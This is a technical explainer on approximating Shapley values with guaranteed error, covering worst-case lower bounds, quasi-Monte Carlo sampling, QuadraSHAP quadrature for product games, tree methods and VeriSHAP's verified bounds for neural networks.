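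An opponent can answer every evaluation as if the game were the null game. If the algorithm evaluates fewer than half of those 10²⁹ coalitions, some hidden game still fits every answer. The Shapley value is 0 in the null game and 0.04 in the hidden game, so no single output can be within less than 0.02 of both. Choosing each coalition based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the answers are the same in both games. A guaranteed error below 0.02 therefore takes at least 5 × 10²⁸ evaluations. By Hoeffding's inequality, sampling reaches the same accuracy with 95% confidence after about 9,300 evaluations.

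The printed proof has a small error in the values it assigns to larger coalitions, which the version above corrects by making them all winning coalitions. The result concerns the number of evaluations, not computing time, so it would hold even if P = NP, and faster algorithms can't avoid it.

Sampling avoids this problem because the opponent has to know in advance which coalitions the algorithm will skip. A deterministic algorithm makes the same choices whenever it receives the same answers, so the opponent can work out the skipped coalitions beforehand. The opponent can't do this when coalitions are drawn at random after the game is fixed. Fixing a sampler's random seed makes its output reproducible but doesn't guarantee its accuracy, because the sampler is then deterministic and there are games on which it fails every time.

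Bachrach and colleagues also proved that no randomised algorithm with polynomially many evaluations can reach *superpolynomial* accuracy, meaning an error, such as 2^(−√n), that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. Here the hidden game makes i matter in only a few randomly chosen coalitions. Suppose its index is one in a billion. With 100 other players, a million evaluations have at most a 1.3% chance of including one of those coalitions. If they include none, the results can't show whether the index is zero.

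### The same argument for Shapley values

A simpler version of the proof, worked out here, applies to Shapley values. Take 100 players and a value function between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. Suppose a deterministic algorithm estimates player i's Shapley value, and every evaluation returns 0. Two games fit those results. In one, every coalition is worth 0, so player i's Shapley value is 0. In the other, the unevaluated coalitions that contain i are worth 1, and all other coalitions are worth 0. Player i's Shapley value is then the total Shapley weight of those unevaluated coalitions.

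The algorithm does best by evaluating the coalitions with the most weight each. Every size has a total weight of 1%, split equally among its coalitions, so the weight per coalition is highest when i joins very few or nearly all of the 99 others. Adding i to at most 2 or at least 97 others takes 2 × (1 + 99 + 4,851) = 9,902 evaluations and covers six of the 100 sizes. The Shapley value is then 0 in one of the two games and 0.94 in the other, so any output is wrong by at least 0.47 in one of them.

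| Coalitions evaluated: i together with | Evaluations | Shapley weight covered | Unavoidable worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 2 or at least 97 others | 9,902 | 6% | 0.47 |
| at most 3 or at least 96 others | 323,600 | 8% | 0.46 |
| at most 4 or at least 95 others | about 7.9 million | 10% | 0.45 |
| at most 44 or at least 55 others | about 2 × 10²⁹ | 90% | 0.05 |

Sampling can estimate one player's Shapley value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence using about 5,900 evaluations. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with 2,951 random marginal contributions, at two evaluations each, when their range is R = 2. The only fact this uses about the game is the range of its values, which is known for accuracy but not for a loss function with no upper limit.

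### What partial knowledge can do

A deterministic guarantee needs information about coalitions that nobody has evaluated, and only knowledge of the game's structure can provide it. In the earlier example, knowing that more data never lowers accuracy confined one missing value to an interval. In a product game, n factors determine all 2ⁿ coalition values, and *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) uses this to compute every player's Shapley value with a certificate.

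Knowing some of the game's structure may not be enough, however. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*, studied games in which adding a player never lowers a coalition's value, and a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. These assumptions are strong, and of the two games in the argument above, only the one that is zero everywhere meets them. But Liben-Nowell and colleagues found another pair that does. In the first game, with 100 players, a coalition of more than 50 is worth twice the number of members beyond 50, and every other coalition is worth nothing. By symmetry, each player's Shapley value is 1. The second game is the same, except that the coalitions of exactly 50 that include a player i, and that the algorithm didn't evaluate, are worth 1. This raises i's value to almost 1.01. A deterministic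 algorithm that evaluates a feasible number of coalitions gets the same values in both games, so it can't guarantee a relative error much below half a percent.

That is far better than an error of 0.47, but this pair of games gives only a lower limit on the error. Liben-Nowell and colleagues left open whether a deterministic method could guarantee a fixed relative error, such as 10%, in all these games with polynomially many evaluations. Permutation sampling can reach any chosen relative error with high probability, using a number of evaluations polynomial in n and 1/ε. (Their original proof of this had an error, which Sasan Maleki's 2015 doctoral thesis corrected.)

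### Choosing the orders evenly

Another approach is to assume only that the game is reasonably smooth. *Quasi-Monte Carlo* methods replace random points with points spread evenly over the space, and they often integrate smooth functions much more accurately. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, applied the idea to orders of joining. They measure how similar two orders are by

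K = exp(−λ × share of player pairs that the two orders rank oppositely),

with λ = 4 in their experiments. Identical orders score 1, and an order and its reverse score e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. One of their methods, *kernel herding*, builds up a sample by repeatedly adding the order least similar to those already in it. They then prove an error bound that involves no probability:

error ≤ discrepancy × norm.

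The *discrepancy* measures how unevenly the sample covers the space of orders. For equally weighted orders, its square is the average similarity within the sample minus the average similarity over all pairs of orders, so computing it requires no coalition evaluations. The *norm* is a property of the game, and it is large when a player's contributions are large or change abruptly between similar orders.

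For source C in the three-source example, which adds 0, 5 or 10 points, the norm is 13.2. If the sample is the order A, B, C and its reverse, the discrepancy is 0.48, so the error is at most 6.3 points. This sample gives an estimate of 5 points and the true value is 4.17, so the bound is correct but loose. Calculating the norm also required C's contribution in all six orders, and the average of those contributions is already the exact answer. With 100 players nobody can calculate the norm, so the bound can guarantee a maximum error only if someone can prove an upper limit on the norm by other means.

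The two-game argument shows how large the norm can be. Evaluating every coalition along 100 orders of 100 players takes at most 9,902 evaluations, because the orders share the empty and full coalitions. If every evaluation returns 0, the estimate for player i is 0, but its true value could be 0.94 or more. For 100 orders chosen by kernel herding, Mitchell and colleagues measured a discrepancy of 0.080 with 50 players and 0.084 with 200. With a discrepancy of that size, the bound can cover an error of 0.94 only if the norm is at least 11, even though no contribution exceeds 1. The bound doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it depends on the norm, which the evaluations don't determine.

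Even the practical gains shrink as the number of players grows. In tests on decision-tree models, kernel herding did well with 8 and 10 input features. With 90 and 107 features, it was less accurate than *antithetic sampling*, which follows each random order with its reverse. With 200 players, herding took four minutes to choose 1,000 orders, and their discrepancy was 0.026, compared with 0.027 for antithetic sampling. The implementation also isn't fully deterministic, because it picks each new order from 25 random candidates.

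Other quasi-Monte Carlo methods face the same difficulty. *A Simpler Analysis of the Bansal-Jiang Quasi Monte-Carlo Algorithm via Haar Wavelets* (2026) notes that for any fixed set of points, some function has an error as large as the classical bounds allow, up to a constant factor. Fixed points also make it impossible to estimate the error statistically, because every run gives the same result. With random sampling, an analyst can repeat the run and see how much the results vary.

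### Are real games adversarial?

Real value functions tend to be much better behaved than the games in these proofs, which are designed to defeat an algorithm. In the 2010 version of their paper, Bachrach and colleagues tested sampling on random weighted voting games with 10 to 13 players. In one game, they allowed up to 2.5% of the Shapley estimates to miss by more than 0.025, but only about 0.001% did. In further tests, about a quarter of the prescribed number of samples was usually enough. A carefully chosen deterministic set of coalitions might also do well on games like these.

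This is a good reason to expect a small error, but it doesn't bound the error for a particular model. Something like the hidden game could plausibly occur in a real network. A backup component that takes over only when about half of the others are off would behave much like player i, and tests that remove only a few components would miss it. To turn "real games are well behaved" into a guarantee, someone has to define "well behaved", for example as more data never lowering accuracy, and prove that the game satisfies the definition. The analyst then knows something about the game's structure, so the impossibility result no longer applies in the same form.

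Sampling needs no such assumption, because Hoeffding's bound already covers the worst game within the stated range.

### When the game comes with a formula

These theorems apply only when the algorithm learns about the game by evaluating coalitions. Witter and colleagues design their estimators for this setting so that they work with any value function. An algorithm that can read a description of the game may do much better. In the earlier majority vote among 50 equal players, symmetry gives every player's value without any evaluations.

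But a game with a short description can still have Shapley values that are hard to compute, as weighted majority games show. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) studies models that predict by averaging the K nearest training examples. With squared error as the loss, its algorithm computes every example's Shapley value deterministically to any tolerance, in time that grows linearly with the number of examples once these are sorted by distance. With absolute error, the paper proves that exact computation is #P-hard in general, even when all neighbours count equally. The algorithm has the complete formula for the game in both cases, so the obstacle with absolute error is computing time, not missing information.

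A trained network also comes with a complete description, because its weights are known. Bachrach and colleagues' theorem therefore does not cover an algorithm that analyses those weights directly instead of only running the network on one coalition after another. For training data, the description is the learning algorithm. It is useful only if it can be used to work out how the model would score on subsets nobody has trained on. That is possible for nearest neighbours, but much harder for a large network trained by many small updates.

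## How do Shapley approximations with a guaranteed error work?

Product games have the kind of structure that a deterministic guarantee needs. Each player j has a fixed number uⱼ, its *factor*, and a coalition's value is the product of its members' factors:

v(S) = ∏ uⱼ, multiplied over the players j in S, with v(∅) = 1.

Mohammadi and colleagues use this structure in QuadraSHAP. Given the factors and a tolerance ε, the method calculates in advance how much computation is enough, then computes every player's Shapley value to within ε.

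In a game with three players, player 1 doubles the value of any coalition it joins, player 2 triples it and player 3 halves it. The empty coalition is worth 1 and all three players together are worth 3, so the Shapley values add up to 2. Player 1 adds 1 when it joins the empty coalition, 3 when it joins player 2, 0.5 when it joins player 3, and 1.5 when it joins both. Weighting these amounts by the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives player 1 a value of 1.417. With 100 players, the same sum would have 2⁹⁹ terms, so QuadraSHAP computes the value from an integral instead.

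### From a sum over coalitions to an integral

Suppose each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders of arrival are equally likely, so a player's expected marginal contribution on arrival is its Shapley value. If player i arrives at time t, each other player is already there with probability t. We can therefore find i's Shapley value by averaging its marginal contribution, for a fixed t, over random coalitions that include each other player with probability t, and then averaging the results over all t from 0 to 1.

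Guillermo Owen put this into a formula in 1972. His *multilinear extension* f(x₁, …, xₙ) is the expected value of a random coalition that includes each player j with probability xⱼ. The function is linear in each xᵢ separately, so its slope in xᵢ is the expected value with player i minus the expected value without it. The Shapley value is the average of that slope when all the probabilities equal t:

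φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (t, …, t) dt.

This holds for every game because a particular coalition of s other players occurs with probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹, and integrating that over t gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the coalition's weight in Shapley's original formula.

For most games the formula saves no work, because the average at a single t still runs over 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions. In a product game the average has a short form. Player j multiplies the coalition's value by uⱼ if present and by 1 if absent, which makes its expected factor 1 − t + t·uⱼ. Since the players join independently, the expected product equals the product of the expected factors. Player i then multiplies the result by uᵢ, which adds uᵢ − 1 times the value already there:

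φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − t + t·uⱼ) dt, where the product runs over all players j other than i.

For player 1 in the example, the integrand is (1 + 2t)(1 − 0.5t) = 1 + 1.5t − t². Its integral is 1 + 0.75 − 0.333 = 1.417, the same as the sum over coalitions.

### Computing the integral exactly

With three players, we can multiply out the brackets and integrate term by term. With hundreds of players, the polynomial's coefficients can become very large and alternate in sign, so rounding errors can be larger than the answer. QuadraSHAP avoids computing the coefficients by using *Gauss-Legendre quadrature*, which replaces the integral with a weighted sum of the integrand's values at m chosen points, called nodes.

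A rule with m nodes is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. The m nodes and m weights are 2m free numbers, as many as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 2m − 1. The integrand for n players has one bracket for each of the other n − 1 players, so its degree is at most n − 1. Therefore ⌈n/2⌉ nodes (half the number of players, rounded up) give the exact Shapley values.

The one-node rule evaluates the integrand at t = 0.5. The two-node rule averages its values at about 0.211 and 0.789. In the example they give:

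| | Player 1 (factor 2) | Player 2 (factor 3) | Player 3 (factor 0.5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 1.5 | 2.25 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| Two nodes | 1.417 | 2.167 | −1.583 | 2 |
| Exact value | 1.417 | 2.167 | −1.583 | 2 |

The integrand has degree 2, which is one too many for a single node.

Most of the arithmetic is the same for every player. At each node, QuadraSHAP multiplies all n brackets together once, then divides by each player's bracket to get the product for that player. The work is therefore proportional to the number of players times the number of nodes, or about n² for exact values. A product of thousands of brackets can be too large or too small for a computer to store, so the program adds logarithms and tracks the signs. If a bracket is zero, the program can't divide by it, so it multiplies the product of the earlier brackets by the product of the later ones.

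*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* compares this kind of calculation with permutation sampling on a product game with 100 players. Its scheme computes one player's value exactly and derives the other 99 from it, with a bound on each error. The scheme took 18,000 arithmetic operations, and its largest error was below 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, within the certified bound of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. Permutation sampling with 100,000 orders took 40 million operations, about 2,000 times as many, and its error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ was also about 2,000 times as large. But the scheme uses the 100 factors directly, while permutation sampling uses only coalition values.

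### Choosing the number of nodes in advance

Exact values for 10,000 players take 5,000 nodes, and a much smaller number is often enough for a useful tolerance. Below the exact count, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the error in player i's value is at most

|uᵢ − 1| × Πᵢ × B(m, Λᵢ).

The first two terms set the scale. Πᵢ is the product of max(1, |uⱼ|) over the other players, so it bounds how large a coalition's value can get before i joins. Λᵢ is the *total relative variation*:

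Λᵢ = Σ |1 − uⱼ| / max(1, |uⱼ|), summed over all players j other than i.

A player with a factor of 1 never changes a coalition's value and adds nothing to Λ. Factors of 2 and 0.5 each add 0.5, a factor of 100 adds 0.99, and no factor of zero or more adds more than 1. When Λ is small, the brackets 1 − t + t·uⱼ hardly change as t goes from 0 to 1, so the integrand is nearly flat and a few nodes are enough to integrate it accurately.

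The last term gives the effect of using m nodes:

B(m, Λ) is the smallest value, over all ρ > 1, of (32/15) × exp(Λ(ρ + 1/ρ − 2)/4) × ρ⁻²ᵐ / (1 − ρ⁻²).

The error bound comes from a classical theorem that limits the quadrature error using the integrand's largest absolute value on an ellipse around the interval from 0 to 1 in the complex plane. ρ sets the size of the ellipse. A larger ellipse makes ρ⁻²ᵐ smaller, but the integrand can then reach larger values, and Λ limits how fast those grow. A computer can find the best ρ in a few steps by solving one equation in one unknown.

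QuadraSHAP chooses the node count as follows:

1. Compute |uᵢ − 1|, Πᵢ and Λᵢ for every player from the factors.
2. Search for the smallest m below ⌈n/2⌉ at which the largest of the n bounds is at most ε.
3. If there is no such m, use ⌈n/2⌉ nodes, which are exact.

The method sets the number of nodes before it computes any Shapley values. The error bound is never smaller than the true error, but it can be several times larger. In the three-player example, the bounds for one node are 0.60, 0.63 and 0.60, while the true errors are all 0.083. A user who asks for ε = 0.7 therefore gets one node, but a user who asks for ε = 0.5 gets two, even though one would have been accurate enough.

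*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme* pointed out that an earlier version of the bound was missing a factor of ρ² in its constant. Without that factor, the bound could shrink to zero when the integrand's degree was exactly twice the number of nodes. This happens in the three-player example with one node, where the bound would have been zero even though the values are off by 0.083. The same paper noted that the formula contained a maximum nobody had bounded, so users couldn't evaluate it. The current version corrects the constant and replaces the unknown maximum with Π and Λ.

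A stricter tolerance requires few extra nodes. Suppose Λ is 1,000 and the scale |uᵢ − 1| × Πᵢ is 1. Tightening ε from a thousandth to a millionth raises the certified count from about 48 nodes to about 63. Permutation sampling would need a million times as many orders for the same improvement. When Λ is large, the node count grows roughly with the square root of Λ, so quadrupling Λ about doubles the number of nodes.

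### Which models are product games?

In all of QuadraSHAP's applications, the players are the input features of one prediction. Absent features take their values from a reference input. If the model's output is a product with one factor per feature, each factor has one value when its feature is present and another when it is absent. The bracket for feature j becomes (1 − t) times the factor's absent value plus t times its present value, and the rest of the method stays the same.

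Many models are sums of such products. Linearity allows QuadraSHAP to handle each product separately and add up the results.

| Model | Output that splits into factors | Products to add up |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson regression and other models with a logarithmic link | Expected count or cost | 1 |
| Logistic regression | Odds | 1 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | Odds | 1 |
| Cox model of survival times | Relative risk | 1 |
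| Kernel methods with product kernels | Prediction | One per training example |
| Decision trees and rule ensembles | Prediction | One per leaf or rule |

If the value function averages over several reference inputs, the number of products is multiplied by the number of references.

The middle column affects how to read the results. A logistic regression splits into factors only if its output is stated as odds. A feature that quadruples the odds raises a probability of 50% to 80%, but a probability of 80% only to 94%, so you can't tell from its credit in odds how far it moved the probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing exact Shapley values for the probability itself is #P-hard.

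Training examples appear in the kernel row only as terms in a sum. The model has already been trained on all of them, and the credit is divided among its features. Crediting the examples would require a formula for how the model changes when some of them are missing. Lyu and Peng have such a formula for nearest-neighbour regression and also use Gauss-Legendre quadrature.

In a product game, each player multiplies the value by the same factor whichever coalition it joins. The three data sources in the earlier example don't form a product game, because source A multiplies accuracy by 1.4 when it joins the empty coalition, 1.33 when it joins B, and 1.25 when it joins C. Any game can be written as a sum of product games, but the sum may need up to 2ⁿ terms, and finding them may require evaluating every coalition. The method saves work only when someone can write down a short sum from knowledge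 of the model.

### How well does the certificate work in practice?

Mohammadi and colleagues first compared the number of nodes the certificate requires with the number actually needed. They trained four kinds of model on synthetic data with 50 to 1,000 features, 30% of them informative. For each combination of model and size, they did five training runs and explained 20 test inputs per run, giving 100 explanations. For each explanation, they computed the exact values, then reduced the number of nodes until the largest error exceeded 10⁻⁶.

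With 1,000 features, exact values take 500 nodes. The certificate asked for far fewer:

| Model | Certified nodes (median) | Most nodes any input really needed | Certified nodes with weaker features | Certified nodes with eight reference inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 4 | 3 | not tested | not tested |
| Poisson regression | 24 | 10 | 13 | 32 |
| Naive Bayes | 30 | 11 | 18 | 42 |
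| Logistic regression | 43 | 14 | 23 | 59 |

No explanation exceeded its guaranteed error, and the largest error at the certified count was 7.9 × 10⁻⁹, less than a hundredth of the tolerance. The kernel model needed only four or five nodes at every size because its settings made each feature matter less as more were added, which kept Λ near 2. For the other models, Λ grew to between 45 and 91.

The fourth column separates the number of features from their combined strength. In the main test, a model with more features also had more total signal. Weakening the features to hold the total signal constant reduced the certified counts by 40% or more. The number of players is therefore a poor guide to the computation required, which depends on how strongly the players change the value.

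Another test used a game whose Shapley values are known from symmetry. Of its 1,000 players, 300 each multiplied the value by ten and the rest had no effect. The certified node count was 33, although 27 nodes were enough, and an exact result took 150. In a version with 50 players, 15 of them active, the certificate saved no nodes because the certified and exact counts were both eight.

In a second experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues tested the method on a Cox model, in which each feature multiplies a patient's risk. They trained the model on 383 patients with lower-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour, using 396,065 measurements of chemical marks on DNA as features. They then explained the predictions for five other patients, with 30 training patients as references. Exact values required 198,033 nodes and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor (GPU). At ε = 10⁻⁶, the certificate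 required 41 to 53 nodes, and the calculation took 0.36 seconds. These times exclude constructing the quadrature rule, which depends only on the number of nodes and can be reused.

Hoeffding's bound for permutation sampling would require about 33 trillion orders to reach an error of 10⁻⁶ for this many players with 95% confidence, even if no marginal contribution were larger than 1. Each order would have 396,065 steps, so sampling with a guarantee is infeasible at this scale and tolerance.

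### Comparisons with other methods

The closest competitor to QuadraSHAP for kernel models is PKeX-Shapley, an earlier exact method by some of the same researchers. Both methods ran on the same processor and computed Shapley values for the same game, so the comparison is fair. With 1,000 features, PKeX-Shapley took 79 seconds per input and QuadraSHAP took 0.055 seconds at ε = 10⁻⁶. With 2,000 or more features, PKeX-Shapley failed to finish within five minutes, while QuadraSHAP took 0.3 seconds with 5,000. These results show that allowing a small error can greatly reduce computing time.

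The comparison with sampling is less even. Mohammadi and colleagues explained text classifiers' predictions for 20 texts from each of four collections. The classifiers had 5,000 features, each based on a word or a pair of words. All methods used the same 30 reference texts per collection.

| Method | Hardware | Time per text (medians across collections) | Median largest error | Error relative to the largest attribution |
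|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuadraSHAP, ε = 10⁻⁵ | GPU | 0.21–0.68 s | 2.5–3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | below 0.00002% |
| KernelSHAP | CPU | 3.2–19.7 s | 0.05–0.10 | 10–43% |
| SamplingSHAP | CPU | 0.4–1.6 s | 0.12–0.15 | 16–85% |

SamplingSHAP is the SHAP library's version of permutation sampling. The running times are of little use for comparing the algorithms, because QuadraSHAP ran on a GPU and the two samplers on CPUs. The errors are hard to interpret too, because each sampler had only 1,000 samples for 5,000 features, which is too few for even one random order of all the features. That is one sample for every five features, whereas the benchmark by Witter and colleagues allowed 40 evaluations per player. Words that appear in neither the text nor the references can't matter, so the effective number of players was smaller than 5,000. Even so, the researchers left out a fifth collection, of long film reviews,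 because the samplers would have needed far more than 1,000 samples.

A larger budget would have made the samplers much more accurate, though their error would still have been far above 10⁻⁸. If KernelSHAP's error falls with the square root of the number of samples, a hundred times as many would reduce it from about 0.07 to 0.007. The experiment shows that sampling was inadequate at this budget, but not how the methods compare when an error of 1% is acceptable.

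### Decision trees

Scott Lundberg and colleagues published TreeSHAP in 2020, long before QuadraSHAP. It computes exact Shapley values for decision trees by working through each tree's branches and combining the contributions of its leaves. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), its running time is proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth.

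Each leaf is a small product game. Suppose a leaf predicts 10 for smokers over 50. In the training data, 40% of people are over 50, and 25% of those smoke. When neither feature is present, the standard *path-dependent* value function sets the leaf's contribution to 10 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1. If age is present and the person is over 50, the tree follows that branch, which multiplies the contribution by 1/0.4 = 2.5. If smoking is present and the person smokes, the factor is 1/0.25 = 4. If a present feature's value leads away from the leaf, its factor is 0.

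For a smoker over 50, the integral gives age 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 points and smoking 3 × 1.75 = 5.25. These add up to 9, the difference between the leaf's full prediction and its share when nothing is known. One node gives the exact integral here because the path contains only two features. The number of nodes needed depends on how many different features appear along a path, so a tree trained on thousands of features may need only a few nodes.

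TreeSHAP's values are exact only for the value function it uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that TreeSHAP supports two value functions, which give different credit whenever features are correlated. One fills in absent features using the training proportions stored in the tree, as above, and the other uses a reference dataset.

Exact formulas can also give wrong results because of rounding errors. TreeSHAP works with polynomial coefficients, and in deep trees it subtracts huge numbers that nearly cancel. Mohammadi and colleagues trained forests up to 100 levels deep on text and checked whether the credit added up to the right total. The sum was off by as much as a billion with TreeSHAP, but by no more than 10⁻¹³ with quadrature. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) reports errors up to 10¹⁵ times larger in Linear TreeSHAP, a faster variant, than in its own quadrature method,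 TreeGrad-Shap. TreeGrad-Shap integrates the slope of the multilinear extension and always uses enough quadrature nodes to be exact, at most half the tree's depth, rounded up.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses eight quadrature nodes for every tree. The fixed number suits modern processors, and the program ran 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP on 12 test models. XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models, has adopted it, so many people now get Shapley values by quadrature without choosing to.

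Eight nodes are provably exact for paths with up to 16 different features. For paths with more, Wettenstein and colleagues rely on experiments, in which using more than eight nodes made no practical difference at the output's precision of about 10⁻⁷. But 10 of their 12 test models had no path with more than 16 different features, so the proof already guaranteed that eight nodes would be exact for those models. Their stability test used the most demanding model, with up to 48 features on a path, and checked only whether the credit added up correctly.

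Eight nodes are not enough for every possible tree. Suppose a tree outputs 0 if any of 48 features is extreme and 1 otherwise, and extreme values are so rare that almost all training examples have none. For an input that is extreme on all 48 features, any one of them is enough to bring the output to 0, so by symmetry each has a Shapley value of −1/48, or −0.02083. Eight nodes give −0.02044. The error of 0.0004 is about 4,000 times the precision that Wettenstein and colleagues report. Trained trees rarely look like this, so eight nodes is a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee the reported precision.

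### Rounding and reference data

Mohammadi and colleagues state their guarantee for exact arithmetic, but ordinary computers round numbers. Even the "exact" rule starts from rounded inputs, because its nodes are mostly irrational. Rounding usually hardly matters, but it did in the text experiment. With a tolerance of ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the GPU version, which stores numbers to about seven digits, had median errors of 2.4 to 4.4 × 10⁻⁸. The largest error was 2 × 10⁻⁷, or 2,000 times the tolerance. The guaranteed bound on the quadrature error held, but the rounding errors were far larger than the quadrature error.

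The error also levels off in the glioma experiment, though below the tolerance. The largest difference from the exact calculation was 1.75 × 10⁻⁷ at tolerances of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.000001. A quadrature error would have shrunk as the number of nodes increased, so the difference probably comes from rounding, either in the fast calculation or in the exact one, which used 198,033 nodes. Mohammadi and colleagues list guarantees for finite precision as future work.

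The guarantee also excludes error from the choice of reference inputs. In the glioma experiment, the value function averages over 30 reference patients, so by linearity each Shapley value is the average of 30 values, one per patient. If those patients are a random sample from a larger population, that average has a standard error of about 18% (1/√30) of the standard deviation of the 30 values. The quadrature adds at most a millionth to it.

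## Can the Shapley values of a neural network be bounded without sampling?

A trained neural network rarely splits into one factor per player, as a product game does. But its weights are known, so an algorithm can use them to bound the network's output for many coalitions at once. *Verified SHAP*, by Boetius and colleagues, introduces VeriSHAP, an algorithm that uses these output bounds to compute a lower and an upper bound on every Shapley value. The bounds on each value tighten the longer the algorithm runs. The players are input features, and absent features take their values from reference inputs.

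The bounds come from neural network verification, where researchers try to prove statements such as "no small change to this image alters its label".

### Bounding many coalitions at once

VeriSHAP groups coalitions into *branches*. A branch fixes some players as present and some as absent, leaves the rest free, and contains every coalition that matches the fixed players. To cover all these coalitions at once, the algorithm lets each free player's switch take any value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). It then uses *bound propagation* to work out, layer by layer, the range of values the network can produce.

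For example, suppose a network has three input features A, B and C, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and a single hidden neuron that outputs max(0, a + b − c). Neurons of this kind, which pass on positive sums and replace negative ones by zero, are called ReLUs. A's marginal contribution is the difference between two copies of the network, one with A switched on and one with A switched off, so there are two neurons to bound:

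contribution of A = max(0, 1 + b − c) − max(0, b − c).

*Interval bound propagation* finds a range for each neuron separately. With B and C free, the first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 2. The true contributions are all 0 or 1. The range is too wide because the first neuron reaches 2 only when B is present and C is absent, and the second neuron is then 1, which makes the difference 1.

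*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of how each neuron depends on b and c. The first neuron's input is never negative, so its output is exactly 1 + b − c. The second neuron's input runs from −1 to 1, and a ReLU bends at 0, so the method encloses its output between two straight lines, b − c from below and (b − c + 1)/2 from above. A's contribution is then

- at most (1 + b − c) − (b − c) = 1, and
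- at least (1 + b − c) − (b − c + 1)/2 = (1 + b − c)/2, which is never below 0.

Here the linear bounds match the true range. In larger networks they are usually too wide as well, though much less so than intervals.

### From branches to Shapley values

Each branch needs a weight, which is the total Shapley weight of its coalitions. If a branch fixes s players, r of them as present, its weight is

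Λ = 1 / [(s + 1) × C(s, r)].

The weight is the chance that, when player i and the s fixed players are put in random order, the r included players come before i and the s − r excluded players come after it. This chance is r!(s − r)!/(s + 1)!. The free players can be anywhere in the order, so the weight doesn't depend on how many there are.

VeriSHAP multiplies each branch's lower and upper bound by its weight and adds up the results. If the total interval is too wide, it picks a branch, splits it into one with a further player present and one with that player absent, and bounds both again. In the example, two splits give A's exact value:

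| Branches | Weight | A's contribution | Bounds on A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C free | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| B present | 1/2 | exactly 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| B absent | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | |
| B present | 1/2 | exactly 1 | 0.833 |
| B absent, C present | 1/6 | exactly 0 | |
| B absent, C absent | 1/3 | exactly 1 | |

Once B is present, neither neuron's input can change sign, so both neurons are linear, and the bounds show that A adds exactly 1 with or without C. VeriSHAP therefore does not need to examine those two coalitions separately. With many players, one such branch can replace billions of evaluations.

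By default, VeriSHAP first splits the branches that add most to the remaining gap, those with the largest product of weight and width. Within a branch, it splits on the player whose switch could change the result most steeply.

### When does the search stop early?

Boetius and colleagues prove that linear bounds are exact for every linear model after one step, without any splitting. Suppose a model's output is 3a + 2b. Intervals put the output between 3 and 5 with A and between 0 and 2 without A, so A's contribution could be anything from 1 to 5. Linear bounds keep the term 2b in the output both with and without A, so it cancels and leaves a contribution of exactly 3. ReLU networks are made of linear pieces, so the search can also stop early on any branch that falls within a single piece.

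This proof covers one player at a time. To avoid repeating work, the version that Boetius and colleagues describe for practical use handles all players together. It bounds coalition values instead of marginal contributions, so the cancellation is lost. For the model 3a + 2b, coalition values lie between 0 and 5, so the first bounds on A's Shapley value are −5 and 5. The shared version can stop splitting a branch only when all the coalitions in it have the same value. In a linear model where every feature matters, that happens only when the branch contains a single coalition.

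Every version takes exponential time in the worst case. A network with about 100 ReLUs can compute the earlier game, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it has an odd number of members and 0 otherwise, for 100 players. Any branch with at least one free player besides i contains coalitions to which i adds 1 and others to which i adds −1, so even perfect bounds on the branch run from −1 to 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ branches with a single coalition each. Reading the weights makes it possible to bound coalitions without evaluating them, but it doesn't remove the #P-hardness described earlier.

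### How far does it get in practice?

Boetius and colleagues trained small networks on standard tabular datasets and explained ten test inputs for each, using 100 reference inputs. They compared VeriSHAP with the SHAP library's program that enumerates all coalitions, on a 48 GB GPU with a ten-minute limit. "Within 10%" means the midpoint of the bounds is off by at most 10% of the network output being explained.

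| Dataset | Features | Hidden neurons | Enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 64 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | failed | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 192 | failed | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | 64 | failed | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel plates | 27 | 16 | failed | 37 s | 322 s | failed |
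| Breast cancer | 30 | 64 | failed | 49 s | 322 s | failed |
| Annealing | 38 | 64 | failed | 269 s | failed | failed |
| Sonar | 60 | 64 | failed | 13 s | failed | failed |

Enumeration was faster than VeriSHAP up to 20 features but then ran out of memory. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 25 features, which have 32 times as many coalitions as 20 features. This is a smaller advance than it seems, because VeriSHAP works through its branches in batches and discards the finished ones, and enumerating coalitions in batches would also reduce memory use. For the car dataset, batched enumeration would have to run a tiny network about 3.4 billion times, which is feasible on a GPU.

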